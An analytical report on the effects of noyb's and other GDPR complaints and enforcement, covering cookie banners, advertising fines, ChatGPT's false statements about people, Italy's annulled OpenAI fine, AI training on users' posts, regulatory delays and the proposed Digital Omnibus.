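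The overall improvement may also overstate noyb's influence. In the same period, the CNIL issued guidelines on cookies and made Google add a "reject" button, and noyb accepts that this contributed. The second scan missed more than half of the 3,672 websites in the first, including any that had switched to other banner software, and the missing sites may have behaved differently. Most of the improvements were partial, and only 78 of the sites that noyb had not contacted became fully compliant.

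Even so, this is the clearest case of noyb changing what companies do, and it happened without any rulings. In October 2022 noyb was still waiting for the first ones on the complaints it had filed in August 2021. Authorities have continued to disagree about such complaints. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board overturned Belgium's dismissal of one against the broadcaster VRT, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026).

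Warnings worked best on companies that had little to lose from a better banner. noyb also examined 36 larger websites that had designed their own banners, including Amazon, Twitter, Google and Facebook, and all refused to settle. Some companies told noyb that they wanted a clear ruling before they complied, or feared that competitors would carry on as before. A binding decision might address these concerns, which a warning can do little about.

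In a 2024 noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its leaders towards compliance, and 62% said the same of fines against other organisations. These are predictions from people whose departments benefit when managers take fines seriously, so the behaviour of the websites is stronger evidence that pressure on one company can influence others.

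### Xandr, Meta's adverts and Gmail

Fines often arrive long after the conduct they punish, as Grindr's did. The Norwegian authority first put that fine at almost €10 million and later reduced it to €5.8 million. AT&T owned Xandr in 2020 and Microsoft bought it in 2022, but the authority didn't fine Xandr until October 2026.

Grindr's data sharing had stopped years before the Xandr decision, so the decision didn't end it. The decision matters because it holds an advertising marketplace responsible for passing on data that it got from apps, including data revealing people's sexual orientation. The authority found that Xandr, which ran the marketplace, had no valid legal basis of its own for doing so. noyb calls this a major blow to the online advertising industry. It may turn out to be one, but there is no evidence yet that other advertising companies have changed what they do.

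A company can also respond to a decision by finding another way to do the same thing. In January 2023, the Irish authority ruled on complaints noyb had filed on the GDPR's first day. It fined Meta and barred it from relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for using their personal data for advertising. Meta switched to another ground, "legitimate interest", and that November began asking users to choose between accepting tracking and paying a monthly subscription. noyb opposes this too. In its own survey, about nine in ten people consented to tracking when the only alternative was to pay, but seven in ten preferred adverts without tracking when offered them. The decision forced Meta to change its terms twice, but most users probably saw much the same adverts as before.

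The Gmail case led to a more specific order. In August 2022, noyb complained to the CNIL that Google was placing adverts that looked like ordinary emails in people's inboxes. The Court of Justice had already ruled that advertising in an inbox needs the user's consent, so the CNIL was enforcing settled law. On 1 September 2025, it fined Google €325 million and ordered the company to stop showing such adverts without consent within six months, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay.

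noyb had chosen its forum well. The rules on email advertising and cookies come from the ePrivacy Directive, a separate law with no lead-authority system, so the CNIL could decide without waiting for Ireland. The case took three years, half as long as Xandr's. But the CNIL is not always quick, even under those rules. It took almost six years to decide noyb's complaint about cookies on the French website of *Vanity Fair*.

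The CNIL imposed part of the Gmail fine because Google had made it hard to refuse cookies when creating an account, a practice that ended in October 2023, almost two years before the decision. The daily penalty gives Google a reason to comply with the order on adverts, but not an overwhelming one, because a year's delay would cost €36.5 million, about a ninth of the fine. noyb's account of the case does not record whether Google met the deadline.

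Other decisions bind a company only in its dealings with one person. In August 2025 the Austrian authority ordered YouTube to answer an access request that a user had made more than six years earlier. It also barred the credit agency KSV1870 from running automated credit checks on one of noyb's complainants without his consent. Both orders are wins for the people concerned. Other users can cite them, but may have to file their own complaints to get the same treatment.

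### Fines without effect

Courts can also undo a decision years later. In May 2018 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained about Amazon's targeted advertising on behalf of about 10,000 people. Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, a record at the time. In March 2026 the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely upheld the findings that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

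The authority must reassess the case, so it could fine Amazon again. For now, almost eight years of work have produced a finding of unlawful conduct and no penalty. noyb was not involved in this case, but its own total of fines includes large ones that companies are still appealing, and those companies could raise the same objections.

Fines can achieve nothing even when the company does not appeal, as with Clearview AI. The US company says it has collected more than 60 billion photos from the internet, and its customers can upload a picture of someone to find others of the same person. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it roughly €100 million in total, and several ordered it to stop processing people's data. Clearview did not contest these decisions. noyb says Clearview ignored them and that the authorities found no way to enforce them against a company in the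 United States. noyb does not count these fines in its €2 billion total.

Europeans' faces stayed in the database even though *The New York Times* had revealed the practice and the authorities agreed that it was unlawful. European regulators have much more leverage over Google or Meta, which have offices, staff and revenue in the EU.

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR allows member states to create criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some breaches. Managers could go to prison if convicted, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that data protection authorities cannot. noyb's annual report, published a year later, mentions no charges. Even if prosecutors do bring charges, the threat will matter mainly to managers who want to travel to Europe.

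## What have European complaints about AI chatbots led to?

noyb has also complained about AI chatbots. noyb's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists its complaints about ChatGPT, Meta's AI plans and those of Twitter, now called X, as enforcement actions, not standard-setting cases. None of them seems to have produced a ruling on whether the company broke the law. Several AI companies did change their products, usually after an authority had stepped in, and sometimes before noyb had complained.

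### How a false answer becomes a data protection case

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so a chatbot's answer about a named person counts as personal data even if it is false. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct wrong data without delay. In addition to the right to access their data, people have a right under Article 16 to have it corrected. In the United States, people whom chatbots have falsely accused have sued for defamation instead. The European rule is broader because it also covers errors that don't harm anyone's reputation, such as a wrong birth date.

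These rights suit a database, where a company can find and correct a wrong entry. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, so it can combine true details about a person with invented ones even though it has no false entry to correct. The developer can train the model further on the correct facts, which may not work for every way of asking, or give it web pages to answer from. The developer can also filter the output so that a name or claim never reaches the user, which is the quickest option but leaves the model unchanged.

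In early 2023, ChatGPT's biography of Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, got the title and date of one of his papers wrong and credited him with several articles he had not written. On 27 March he asked OpenAI for the data it held on him and for a correction. OpenAI first treated the matter as settled because it had stopped ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. His lawyer, Gawronski (2023), quotes OpenAI's next reply in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*. The company said it was "unable to change the information" but offered to keep ChatGPT from generating his name. For someone whose work is public, such a block also removes true statements, and it could affect other people with the same name.

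OpenAI says it warns users that answers may be wrong. In May 2024, a European Data Protection Board taskforce took the preliminary view that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. National authorities had used the taskforce to compare their ChatGPT investigations.

It is unclear what would satisfy the accuracy requirement in Article 5 of the GDPR. OpenAI can argue that nobody can correct every possible output of a language model, so blocking is all anyone can reasonably ask. noyb argues that a company should not let a system generate statements about people if the company cannot make them accurate. Because Article 5 also ties accuracy to the purpose of the processing, OpenAI might add that ChatGPT exists to write plausible text, not to keep records. That argument is hard to maintain when so many people use ChatGPT to look things up.

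### The complaints about ChatGPT

Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority on 29 August 2023. He asked it to enforce his rights of access and correction and to make OpenAI hand over its assessment of ChatGPT's risks to personal data. Silicon UK reported that the authority had confirmed it was investigating and would put questions to OpenAI. No decision seems to have followed.

noyb filed its first ChatGPT complaint in Austria on 29 April 2024, for a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong. The case log, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, gives the steps since then. On 23 May the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, and said that if this failed it would send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment. On 22 June OpenAI answered the complainant's access request, incompletely in noyb's view. noyb asked the Austrian authority to keep the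 case, but on 6 September the authority concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units on 20 January 2025. That is the last entry, and the log still listed the case as pending in late 2025, nineteen months after noyb filed it.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the story, but it got his home town and number of sons right, and the age gap between the boys was nearly right. According to noyb (2025), OpenAI answered his complaint with a template.

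On 20 March 2025 noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. OpenAI had already released a model that searches the web, which made ChatGPT less likely to repeat the story. That change helped Holmen most, but it probably had nothing to do with him.

Olejnik and noyb both tried to keep their cases out of Ireland. Gawronski argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no say over how ChatGPT used data, and cited a 2019 case in which France's authority had fined Google on the same reasoning. In Holmen's case, noyb named only the US company as respondent and said a LinkedIn search had found just 22 employees in Dublin, mostly in sales and customer support. This failed too, and by 30 June 2025 the Irish authority was in charge of the case. noyb's log has no entry after that date and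 still showed the complaint as pending in late 2026, some twenty months after filing.

At least one ChatGPT complaint has closed. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models and for the names of the companies it had exchanged their data with. Unhappy with the answer, they complained to the Dutch data protection authority that October. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), the Dutch authority took six months to transfer the file to Ireland, and the Commission took almost six more to write to OpenAI. OpenAI then replied within three weeks, with a copy of the person's data and an account of who had received it.

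The person was still dissatisfied, so OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that will not find every passage about someone. It had searched for this person's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The Irish authority asked the person to object if this was not enough, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as withdrawn.

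The complaint almost certainly got this person a fuller answer, but it produced no finding on whether searching by email address is enough. Such a search would not have helped Holmen, because ChatGPT's story was linked to his name. Amicable resolutions like this one are typical. Of the 208 cross-border complaints that the Irish authority concluded in 2025 through the EU's cooperation procedure, 163 ended in amicable resolutions and six in decisions, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*.

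### Italy's ban and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted months before any of these complaints. On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed paying users' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit card numbers. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline there.

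Beyond the bug, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali objected in its emergency order that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out each condition and the company's response.

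By 28 April, OpenAI had reported meeting the first seven requirements. It had published a privacy notice covering training, created a form through which Europeans could object or ask for deletion, and let users opt out of training on their conversations. It also stopped relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training and claimed a legitimate interest instead, one of the two options the Garante had allowed. New users had to enter a date of birth, and those under 13 could not open an account. ChatGPT was soon back online in Italy.

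Parts of OpenAI's response were weak. A child could type a false date of birth, and OpenAI did not choose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages until September. The Garante had asked for a tool that would let people have false data corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction and that people could use the form or send an email. The Garante had also demanded an information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI gave an interview to *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers without consulting the Garante, which objected strongly.

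In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people poorly, had not verified ages and had not run the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. The Garante did not penalise OpenAI over the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, an issue it had raised in 2023.

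The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining any of these findings. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The court accepted that the Garante had been entitled to begin formal proceedings three weeks earlier, but held that it should have handed the case to Ireland in February and had no power to impose a fine in November.

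The Garante argued that it had sent Ireland the ongoing breaches and kept only those that OpenAI had completed before February 2024, while there was still no lead authority. The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already adopted a final decision. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante read this as limiting the rule to such breaches, but Colla took it to mean only that they are the usual case. She also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to study the nature of a breach before deciding who had the power to investigate it. She noted that other authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

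Her reading is the tidier one, but it lets a company take a case away from an authority by opening an office in another country, even after a long investigation. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) points out that the court made no finding on whether OpenAI had that aim. *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, advises AI companies to treat the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as a strategic matter.

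The Garante does not seem to have appealed. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches, which remain undecided. The authority would be examining events that were already three years old when the Italian fine was overturned.

### Training on people's posts

In 2024 Meta told European users that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they objected. On 6 June noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries that Meta would use "massive amounts of personal data" for an unspecified AI technology. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request.

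The pause lasted almost a year. In that time, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which the Board adopted in December 2024, and Meta revised its plan. Meta notified all users again, gave them more time, simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps. It also added steps to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. Meta still planned to use adults' public posts by default, but noyb wanted it to ask for consent first.

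The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, tried to stop the revised plan in court, but on 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused its request for an urgent order. The court's preliminary view was that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Meta started training a few days later. The European Commission has since proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

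The Cologne decision went against the complainants' side. It came from urgent proceedings, so it does not settle the law, but it is the closest there is to a ruling on the central question. The Irish authority has avoided ruling. It says it has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant, and it has required Meta to report on whether the safeguards work. None of noyb's eleven complaints seems to have led to a decision.

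In the summer of 2024, users discovered that X was training its AI model, Grok, on their public posts by default. In August, Ireland's data protection authority itself applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, the first time it had used that power. X agreed to stop using the posts, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024).

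The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry, again on its own initiative, into whether training Grok on Europeans' public posts was lawful. The authority was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

### Grok's images and other chatbots

The Irish authority's next inquiry into X concerned Grok's output. PBS News' *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* recounts that in January 2026 Grok began altering photographs to undress people at users' request, and that researchers said some of the images appeared to show children. The company added some restrictions, which European authorities considered inadequate. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its inquiry on 17 February. It had been in contact with X since the first media reports, according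 to Security Affairs' *Irish regulator probes X after Grok allegedly generated sexual images of children*, so journalism and public anger seem to have prompted this inquiry. The European Commission and regulators in Britain and several other countries were also investigating.

The Garante also acted on news reports about Replika, a chatbot that serves as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, after these reports and its own tests pointed to risks for children, it ordered Replika's US developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Luka apparently had no EU establishment. If so, no other authority could claim the case, and the fine does not have the flaw that led to OpenAI's being overturned.

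The Garante issued the same kind of order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. It had asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected, around the time Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained about the service. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The order was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively shut out of the Italian market.

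Some chatbot complaints target companies that use a model rather than the company that built it. In June 2025 noyb complained in Austria about the dating app Bumble, which sends people's profiles to OpenAI so that ChatGPT can suggest an opening message. In *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law* (2025), noyb objects that Bumble shows users a banner with an "Okay" button, as if asking for consent, while claiming a legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. If noyb is right, a regulator could decide this complaint without ruling on how language models work, which might make it easier to win than the complaints against OpenAI.

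### Did the complaints cause the changes?

The Cross-Border Data Forum article, written the day after the Rome judgment, sums up Europe's enforcement against generative AI as "one fine, zero survivors". This is right about ChatGPT's launch, on which only the Garante had published a final decision, but it overlooks Replika. The article also argues that authorities achieved a good deal without fines, citing OpenAI's privacy notice and opt-out, Meta's pause and X's undertaking.

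Some of the changes that followed European complaints did more than others. The bans in Italy and X's undertaking stopped a practice, at least for a time. Most of the others gave people better information and an easier way to object, while the company kept training on their data by default. Those changes help people who read notices and fill in forms. They also don't bind other companies, which have only the Board's general opinion and the Cologne ruling to guide them.

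These changes are harder to attribute to complaints than those that followed noyb's cookie banner campaign. The Italian ban on ChatGPT followed press reports. X gave its first undertaking on 8 August 2024, four days before noyb filed nine complaints against it. Those complaints may have contributed to the inquiry that the Irish authority opened in April 2025, but the authority had already taken X to court over the same practice.

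Meta's pause is the best evidence that the complaints had an effect, since it came so soon after them. They are very unlikely to have worked as legal proceedings, because the Greek authority confirmed receipt of its complaint only four days before Meta paused. If they mattered, it was probably because eleven simultaneous filings drew attention and made it awkward for the Irish authority to let the plan proceed. Meta also paused in Britain after the UK's regulator asked it to, even though noyb had not complained to that regulator. Public objections to the plan may have been enough in both places.

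In March 2025, LinkedIn told the Irish authority that it intended to train AI models on European members' data. No complaint seems to have prompted the review that followed, but LinkedIn still agreed to use less data from a shorter period, do more to keep out the data of under-18s, and filter sensitive material such as trade union content. OpenAI made smaller changes before it launched ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant, in the EU that July. It gave the Irish authority a technical demonstration, then rewrote its safety and privacy guidance and added a notice to urge users to monitor the agent.

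So the Irish authority can get changes much like those Meta made without a complaint, if the company comes to it first. But LinkedIn came after Meta's pause, when the Board had already issued its opinion and any company could see that a launch might be delayed for a year. If noyb's complaints helped cause the pause, they may have influenced LinkedIn too.

Accuracy is the issue on which authorities have done least without complaints. The Garante raised it in 2023 but left it out of the fine, and the Irish authority's discussions with Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI dealt mostly with training data and notices. The complaints by Olejnik, Holmen and noyb's public figure are the main reason that any European regulator still has to decide whether blocking a false statement is enough. All three complaints have been pending for more than a year and a half, and OpenAI's models have since changed so much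 that regulators may first have to establish whether ChatGPT still gets facts about these people wrong.

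## Why do so many complaints stall, and what could speed them up?

A cross-border complaint can wait months before anyone investigates it. noyb's first ChatGPT complaint took almost nine months to get from the Austrian authority to the Irish unit that handles it. Authorities must first agree on which of them is in charge. In 2025 they opened 1,173 procedures to settle that question, according to *Clarity in action*, the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

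In 2025, authorities also registered 414 new cross-border cases, started 1,299 procedures under the GDPR's rules for joint decisions (Article 60), and issued 572 final decisions. These totals don't describe a single group of cases. The 572 decisions are among the 1,299 procedures, one case can lead to several procedures, and a decision in 2025 may close a case from 2019. There were more final decisions than new cases, so the backlog may be shrinking, but the totals don't show how old the remaining cases are.

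A "final decision" may not resolve the legal question. Under the Board's guidelines, an authority that settles a cross-border complaint amicably still records the outcome as a final decision, so Ireland's 163 amicable resolutions could account for more than a quarter of the 572 final decisions. A settlement may be the quickest way for a complainant to get what they asked for, but it leaves the law unclear, so the next person with the same problem has to start again.

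Open disputes between authorities are rare, which the Board takes as a sign of consensus. It may be right, but a lead authority can also avoid a dispute by delaying a draft until the others seem likely to accept it, and that delay would not appear in the statistics.

Appeals add years after a decision. In 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) was a party to 15 cases in the EU's courts. Meta's 2022 challenge to a ruling on children's Instagram data and its 2023 challenge to the ruling behind its €1.2 billion fine were both still pending when the Board published its report in April 2026. WhatsApp contested a 2021 ruling, and the Court of Justice did not decide until February 2026 whether the company could bring that challenge. The Board's secretariat, which helps to defend these cases, has 47 staff, which its head, Isabelle Vereecken, considers too few.

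Complainants can face delays in court too. One asked the Board for the file on a case against Facebook, and the Board refused on the grounds that its ruling had not harmed the complainant. The General Court ruled for the complainant in July 2025, but the European Commission appealed.

### What the fine rate measures

In January 2025 noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities end in a fine. It compared the number of fines with the number of cases from 2018 to 2023, using statistics the authorities had given the European Data Protection Board.

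Both numbers depend heavily on national habits. The GDPR does not define a complaint, so one authority may open a case for a letter that another would answer informally. Fines vary even more. The 30 countries in the Board's table for 2025 imposed 2,161 fines between them. Slovakia imposed 542, a quarter of the total, and they averaged about €865. Ireland imposed four, which averaged €133 million. Ireland and France together accounted for 4% of the fines and 88% of the money. An authority could therefore raise its fine rate by sending small penalties to local businesses, without ever touching the companies that hold most people's data. (The Board puts the year's total at €1.15 billion in its text, but its country figures add up to €1.16 billion.)

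A low fine rate doesn't show that authorities are failing. Some complaints are unfounded or have nothing to do with data protection. Others end when the company hands over the missing data, which is all many people want when they complain about an access request. A better measure would be how often the breach stopped after a well-founded complaint, and how long that took, but authorities don't seem to publish this.

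The 1.3% matters more for deterrence, because a company deciding whether to comply will consider how likely a fine is. A noyb survey of data protection professionals suggests that fines against other companies influence that decision. If fines are rare and arrive six years late, the threat is weak, even if the authority has good reasons in each case.

### What authorities owe a complainant

Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice set out what a complainant can demand. The first, in case C-26/22 in December 2023, concerned people whose remaining debts a court had discharged after insolvency. Germany's public register deleted this information after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept it for three years. When those affected complained to the authority in Hesse, it rejected their complaints and argued that a court could review its answer only lightly, much like the reply to a petition.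 The Court of Justice held that a national court must review the authority's decision in full, on the facts as well as the law.

Case C-768/21, from September 2024, also came from Hesse. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The authority took no action against the bank, but the customer wanted a fine. The Court held that an authority need not use its corrective powers if the company has already fixed the problem and a sanction is not needed to enforce the law.

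The third ruling, C-416/23, came in January 2025. Austria's authority had received 77 complaints against various organisations from one man in about 20 months, and it refused to deal with one of them because he had filed so many. The Court held that an authority cannot refuse a complaint only because the person has filed many others. It must show an abusive intention, for example that the person wants to obstruct its work and has no real interest in protecting their rights. The Court also said that member states must give authorities enough resources to handle the complaints they receive. Handling them will get harder as chatbots help people write more complaints.

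So a complainant is entitled to a proper examination and an answer that a court can check, but has no right to have the company punished. None of the three rulings sets a time limit for the examination.

### The complaint about VRT

Authorities can also spend years deciding whether a complaint is legitimate before they look at what it alleges. noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority (DPA) about the cookie banner of VRT, a Flemish public broadcaster. The client had been a trainee at noyb when work on the complaint began. Austria passed the case to Belgium in 2023, according to a timeline from the Belgian DPA (2026).

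The Belgian authority proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain. It thought noyb had planned the complaint and told its client how to file it, when the client should have been instructing noyb.

In 2024 the Belgian data protection authority ordered the news publisher Mediahuis to change its cookie banners after complaints from noyb. Mediahuis appealed, and in 2025 the Market Court in Brussels annulled the order and found that noyb had abused its right to complain. The authority then dismissed 16 other cookie complaints from noyb, partly because of that judgment, and nobody appealed.

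The authority could not dismiss three further complaints on its own, because they had come through Austria. The Austrian authority objected, and the complainants later withdrew two of the three, leaving only the VRT complaint. Belgian and Austrian courts had ruled in opposite ways on such complaints, so neither authority felt able to give way. The dispute went to the Board, which on 28 May 2026 adopted its first binding decision since 2023.

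Under EU law, someone abuses a right, roughly, when they use it in a way that defeats its purpose (the objective part) and do so to gain an advantage the law was not meant to give (the subjective part). The EDPB (2026) found that the Belgian authority had shown neither part, and told it to examine the merits. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) explains that the authority has to prove abuse, and that the EDPB saw no concrete evidence that noyb had pursued interests other than the complainant's.

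The Belgian authority began that examination on 9 July 2026, about three years after it received the complaint. Nobody has ruled on the banner yet. The next draft decision must go back to the other authorities. If the final decision goes against VRT, the broadcaster could presumably appeal to the Market Court, which has already sided with Mediahuis.

### Who should set a regulator's priorities?

McCann FitzGerald, which advises businesses, warns of "industrialised GDPR complaints" produced with software like noyb's. Complainants in the cookie campaign were often outside the sites' intended audience and had never asked the companies for anything. Any group could now copy this method, and authorities would struggle to turn the complaints away.

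It is fair to worry that large batches of complaints will pull regulators away from more serious cases. Authorities have limited staff and cannot refuse complaints just because there are many, so a group with good software can file enough to take up a large part of a regulator's year. Belgium alone received a few dozen of noyb's complaints about cookie banners, and handling them leaves less time for cases such as a hospital that leaks patient records.

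Without organised complainants, many breaches would never reach a regulator. A misleading banner wastes a few seconds of each visitor's time, so almost nobody will spend an evening writing a complaint, even if millions of people see it. Individuals also rarely have the tools to detect tracking or the money to appeal. The EU's legislators knew this when they let non-profits represent people. Where national law does not let a non-profit complain without a client, a group that finds a breach has to look for someone affected, and one of its own trainees is an obvious choice.

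The objection is stronger against the number of complaints than against who filed them. Authorities can limit the burden by deciding a few typical cases first and applying the result to the rest. They also have discretion over sanctions. Arguing about who had the idea for a complaint is a poor way to save time, because checking VRT's banner would probably have taken far less work than the dispute over whether to check it.

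### Deadlines and suits against authorities

In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and up to 12 more in a complex case. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases allows 12 months. Authorities will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has ended the breach and the complainant does not object in time.

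These rules apply from 2 April 2027 and cover only new cases, so the complaints about ChatGPT will probably stay under the old ones. The deadlines also only cover the period up to the draft decision. Objections and a referral to the Board can follow, and a complex case could still take three years or more to reach a decision, which someone could then challenge in court. Still, 27 months would be much better than the ten years Schrems waited for a decision on Facebook's data transfers. Early closure could make informal endings even more common.

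Complainants can already sue an authority that does nothing, and this sometimes works. In January 2019, noyb complained about how the music service Spotify answered access requests. Sweden's authority had still not decided by 2022, so noyb took it to court and won a ruling that the complainant could demand a decision. The authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) in June 2023, more than four years after the complaint but within a year of the ruling.

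Few individuals could sue an authority for failing to act on a complaint, because they may have to do so abroad, in a foreign language, and pay the authority's costs if they lose. Such lawsuits are therefore better suited to organisations that can choose one promising case and pay for it.

### Collective actions

A collective action bypasses the regulator. Under a 2020 EU directive, approved non-profits can ask a court to order a company to stop a practice, compensate the people affected, or both. Claiming for many people at once matters because individual awards are small. In November 2024, in a case about phone numbers and other details that outsiders had scraped from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is itself damage. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. Hardly anyone would sue for €100, but a claim for a million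 people would come to €100 million. A few weeks after the ruling, the German consumer federation vzbv filed a collective action over the same leak.

noyb threatened Meta with a collective action in May 2025, shortly before the company began training AI on Europeans' posts. It warned of an injunction and of a possible claim for damages across the EU. Meta went ahead, and noyb does not appear to have brought that case.

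Cases elsewhere have been slow, with mixed results. In March 2023 a court in Amsterdam held, in a collective case under older Dutch law, that Facebook had unlawfully used Dutch users' data for about ten years. The ruling did not award anyone money. Another Dutch case, against the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking, failed in 2021 because the court did not accept that the group bringing it represented enough people. An appeal court revived it in 2024, so the parties spent years arguing over whether the case could begin, much as the authorities did with VRT.

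Collective actions have other limits. People who live outside the country where a group sues must sign up to share in any compensation, and the loser may have to pay the winner's costs. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, largely bars outside investors from funding lawsuits. Unlike an authority, a court also cannot inspect a company on its own initiative, so claimants need good evidence before they start.

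### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The law may also change while complaints are pending. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines took effect in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. Member states opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, their ambassadors agreed on a text that includes a version of the proposal in a new Article 88bis on AI, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. A company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep their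 right to object. Training data could contain sensitive data, such as health records, only incidentally. The company would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb argues that the article's safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. This is largely right, since the GDPR already includes the right to object and the duty to take protective measures. noyb also argues that the article would make AI processing lawful automatically, which seems overstated if the balancing test remains. But that test protects people only if someone enforces it, and an authority or court would find it harder to rule against a company once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

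Other parts of the member states' position would also affect what outsiders can find out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But they added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the people behind it. An AI developer that bought training data in this form might therefore not have to answer those people's access requests.

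The other change would make access requests easier to refuse. Under the Commission's proposal, as quoted by Mondaq, a company could reject a request or charge for it if the person abused their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Many useful requests have other purposes. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*), and noyb's volunteers used them to study CRIF's scores. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities wanted the test to depend instead on whether the person intended abuse.

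A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved in that direction. One of its examples of abuse is provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. The draft would also apply the same standard for excessive requests to complaints sent to authorities. Under the draft, repeated complaints are not excessive in themselves, which fits the ruling on the man with 77 complaints, but repetition may indicate abuse. An authority could try to use that provision to dismiss a campaign like noyb's. Cornelißen notes that the member states' announcement in October did not make clear how much easier refusals would become.

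None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article, which may still be accurate, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Once the Parliament has settled its position, it must negotiate a final text with the Council.

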